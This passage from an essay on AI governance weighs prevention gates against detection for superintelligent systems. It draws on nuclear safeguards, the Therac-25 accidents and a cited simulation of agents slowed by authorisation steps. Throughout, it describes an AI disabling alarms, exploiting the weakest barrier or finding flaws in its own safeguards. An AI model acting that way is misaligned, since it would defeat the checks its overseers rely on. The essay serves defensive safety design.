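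If people notice and stop nine out of ten breaches before they cause harm, ten years become about as dangerous as one year without detection. But the alarm must not share the barriers' weaknesses. If an AI that takes over the controller can also disable the alarm, people will notice far fewer than nine out of ten breaches.

If the first breach causes immediate and irreversible harm, detection comes too late to prevent it, and the risk returns to 8.6% a year. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1% would then require better barriers, each with at most about a 1 in 9,000 chance of failing in a year, instead of 1 in 100.

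Backup barriers also need inspection, because one can fail unnoticed while the other still holds. Suppose an attacker has to defeat two barriers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing per year. If nobody checks them, the chance that both have failed after ten years is about 0.9%. If somebody finds and repairs every failed barrier within a week, the chance that both are ever down at once over the same period falls to about 0.004%.

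All these figures are calculated as if failures were accidents, but a superintelligent attacker would look for the weakest barrier. A cipher also doesn't have a new 1% chance of breaking each year, because a fast attack on it either exists or doesn't. The "99%" may therefore only describe how confident the defenders are. If they are wrong, the cipher is as vulnerable in its first year as in its tenth, and how long it lasts depends on how soon the AI finds the attack.

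### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to combine equipment that is hard to misuse with inspections that look for misuse. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017), the agency's safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early.

Scherer, Bojja and colleagues, in *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, distinguish "intrinsic features" from "extrinsic measures". Intrinsic features belong to a plant's technical design, such as fuel that would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. Extrinsic measures include treaties, export agreements and inspections. Under the basic principle in the IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project*, both are essential, and "neither can be considered sufficient by itself".

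Good design is also supposed to help inspectors. The IAEA's *More on INPRO Methodology* says that diverting nuclear material should be "difficult and detectable". For a gate, this would mean choosing a design that outsiders can inspect and that keeps records they can check, even if a sealed design would be slightly harder to attack. The agency's approach also aims to make it less likely that several barriers fail for the same reason. *INPRO Methodology for Proliferation Resistance of Fast Reactors and Fuel Cycles* (Bojja and Scherer, 2025) calls for design features that are "redundant and diverse".

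Resistant designs can reduce the number of inspections. A paper from the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade suggests that they could slow the growth in inspection work and let the agency concentrate on the most worrying parts of the fuel cycle. But sometimes fewer inspections are needed only because of another kind of detection. In an example from the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency could cut its visits to a reactor from four a year to one if it were sure that the country had no undeclared plants for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors would have to look for such plants to be sure.

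Hidden plants are the nuclear equivalent of unregistered chips, and the IAEA has gradually shifted its attention towards them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015) describes how, since the early 1990s, the agency has relied less on routine accounting for declared material and more on analysing a country's entire nuclear profile. Establishing that nothing is hidden is difficult. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), as of the end of 2022 the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities in 74 countries and had concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A plant's resistant design doesn't help with this, and Scherer and colleagues note that their assessments cover only declared systems.

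The work takes a lot of people and equipment. In one year, the IAEA maintained 1,414 surveillance cameras, had 25,600 seals in place and spent 14,066 days in the field. The more quickly someone could turn material into a bomb, the more often the IAEA inspects it. According to IAEA training slides, the goal is to detect the loss of unused weapons-usable material, such as separated plutonium, within one month. The goal is three months for weapons-usable material still in used fuel, and twelve for material that would need further processing such as enrichment.

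Someone could set similar deadlines for AI. A group that diverts a thousand chips may need months to train a model, so a monthly inspection could catch it. But a forged rule file takes effect as soon as the controller loads it, so a monthly inspection would be far too slow unless the controller had a built-in delay.

The comparison is too optimistic for AI in other ways. Bojja and Scherer use 8 kilograms as the significant quantity of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might take. Better algorithms don't reduce that amount, but they can reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI system. A superintelligent system might also look for flaws in its own safeguards, which a reactor can't do. If nuclear inspectors still can't rely on design alone, the people governing a superintelligent system probably can't either.

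Nuclear inspection may have one alternative. Scheinman, in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, sees no acceptable substitute for safeguards short of some form of international ownership and control of the nuclear fuel cycle, which the United States proposed in 1946. For AI, the equivalent would be an international body that owned all advanced chips and the factories that make them. This would remove national owners who might cheat, but somebody would still have to search for chips the body didn't own and check that its staff weren't misusing the chips it did own.

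### When detection would come too late

The case for replacing detection with prevention is strongest where a violation does fatal harm before anyone can respond. Suppose an AI controls a radiotherapy machine that can give a lethal overdose in seconds. If software detects the overdose afterwards, the staff learn that the patient is likely to die, but they cannot undo the dose.

The domain is also closed. The AI can harm the patient only through the beam, doctors know roughly which doses are dangerous, and a sensor can measure the dose. The gate could therefore be a simple circuit that adds up the radiation delivered and cuts the power at a fixed limit. It needs no network connection and no updatable rules, so there is no signing key to steal. A superintelligent system that could send the circuit only "beam on" and "beam off" would have very few ways to manipulate it.

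The Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents support this argument. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its predecessor had some of the same software faults, but independent hardware interlocks kept those faults from hurting patients. The Therac-25's designers relied on software instead. Detection came too late for the first patients, and it failed to protect the next ones because the manufacturer at first refused to believe that the machine could overdose anyone.

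Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a more dangerous version of this situation as a "disaster waiting to happen". In this version, equipment that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and only a narrow authorisation step keeps an AI from using it. The AI doesn't have to invent anything or spend months gathering resources, so there may be no suspicious preparations to detect, and the authorisation step has to work the first time.

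Luuk also simulated how much intelligence helps an agent that has to obtain permission. The agent solves a problem by testing ideas, most of which are useless, and every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, each pick succeeds with probability

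β + (1 − β)*r*.

When useful ideas are very rare, *r* is close to zero, and an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds almost nine times as often as one with β = 0.1. In a simulated digital environment, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster. When ten of the 100 steps also required a slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times faster, because both agents waited equally long for permission.

The simulation assumes that the agents can't bypass the authorisation, so it measures how much a working gate would slow them but doesn't test whether a real gate would work. Luuk also expects less protection in purely digital domains, where an AI can try things much faster. In the simulations, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical environment, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk therefore recommends deliberately keeping physical steps in the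 process. The radiotherapy circuit does this by making the beam's power depend on a switch that no software can operate.

Someone still has to check the circuit's dose sensor, because a sensor that reads too low would let the machine deliver too much radiation. But a hospital physicist can do this every morning before the first patient arrives, without knowing anything about the AI.
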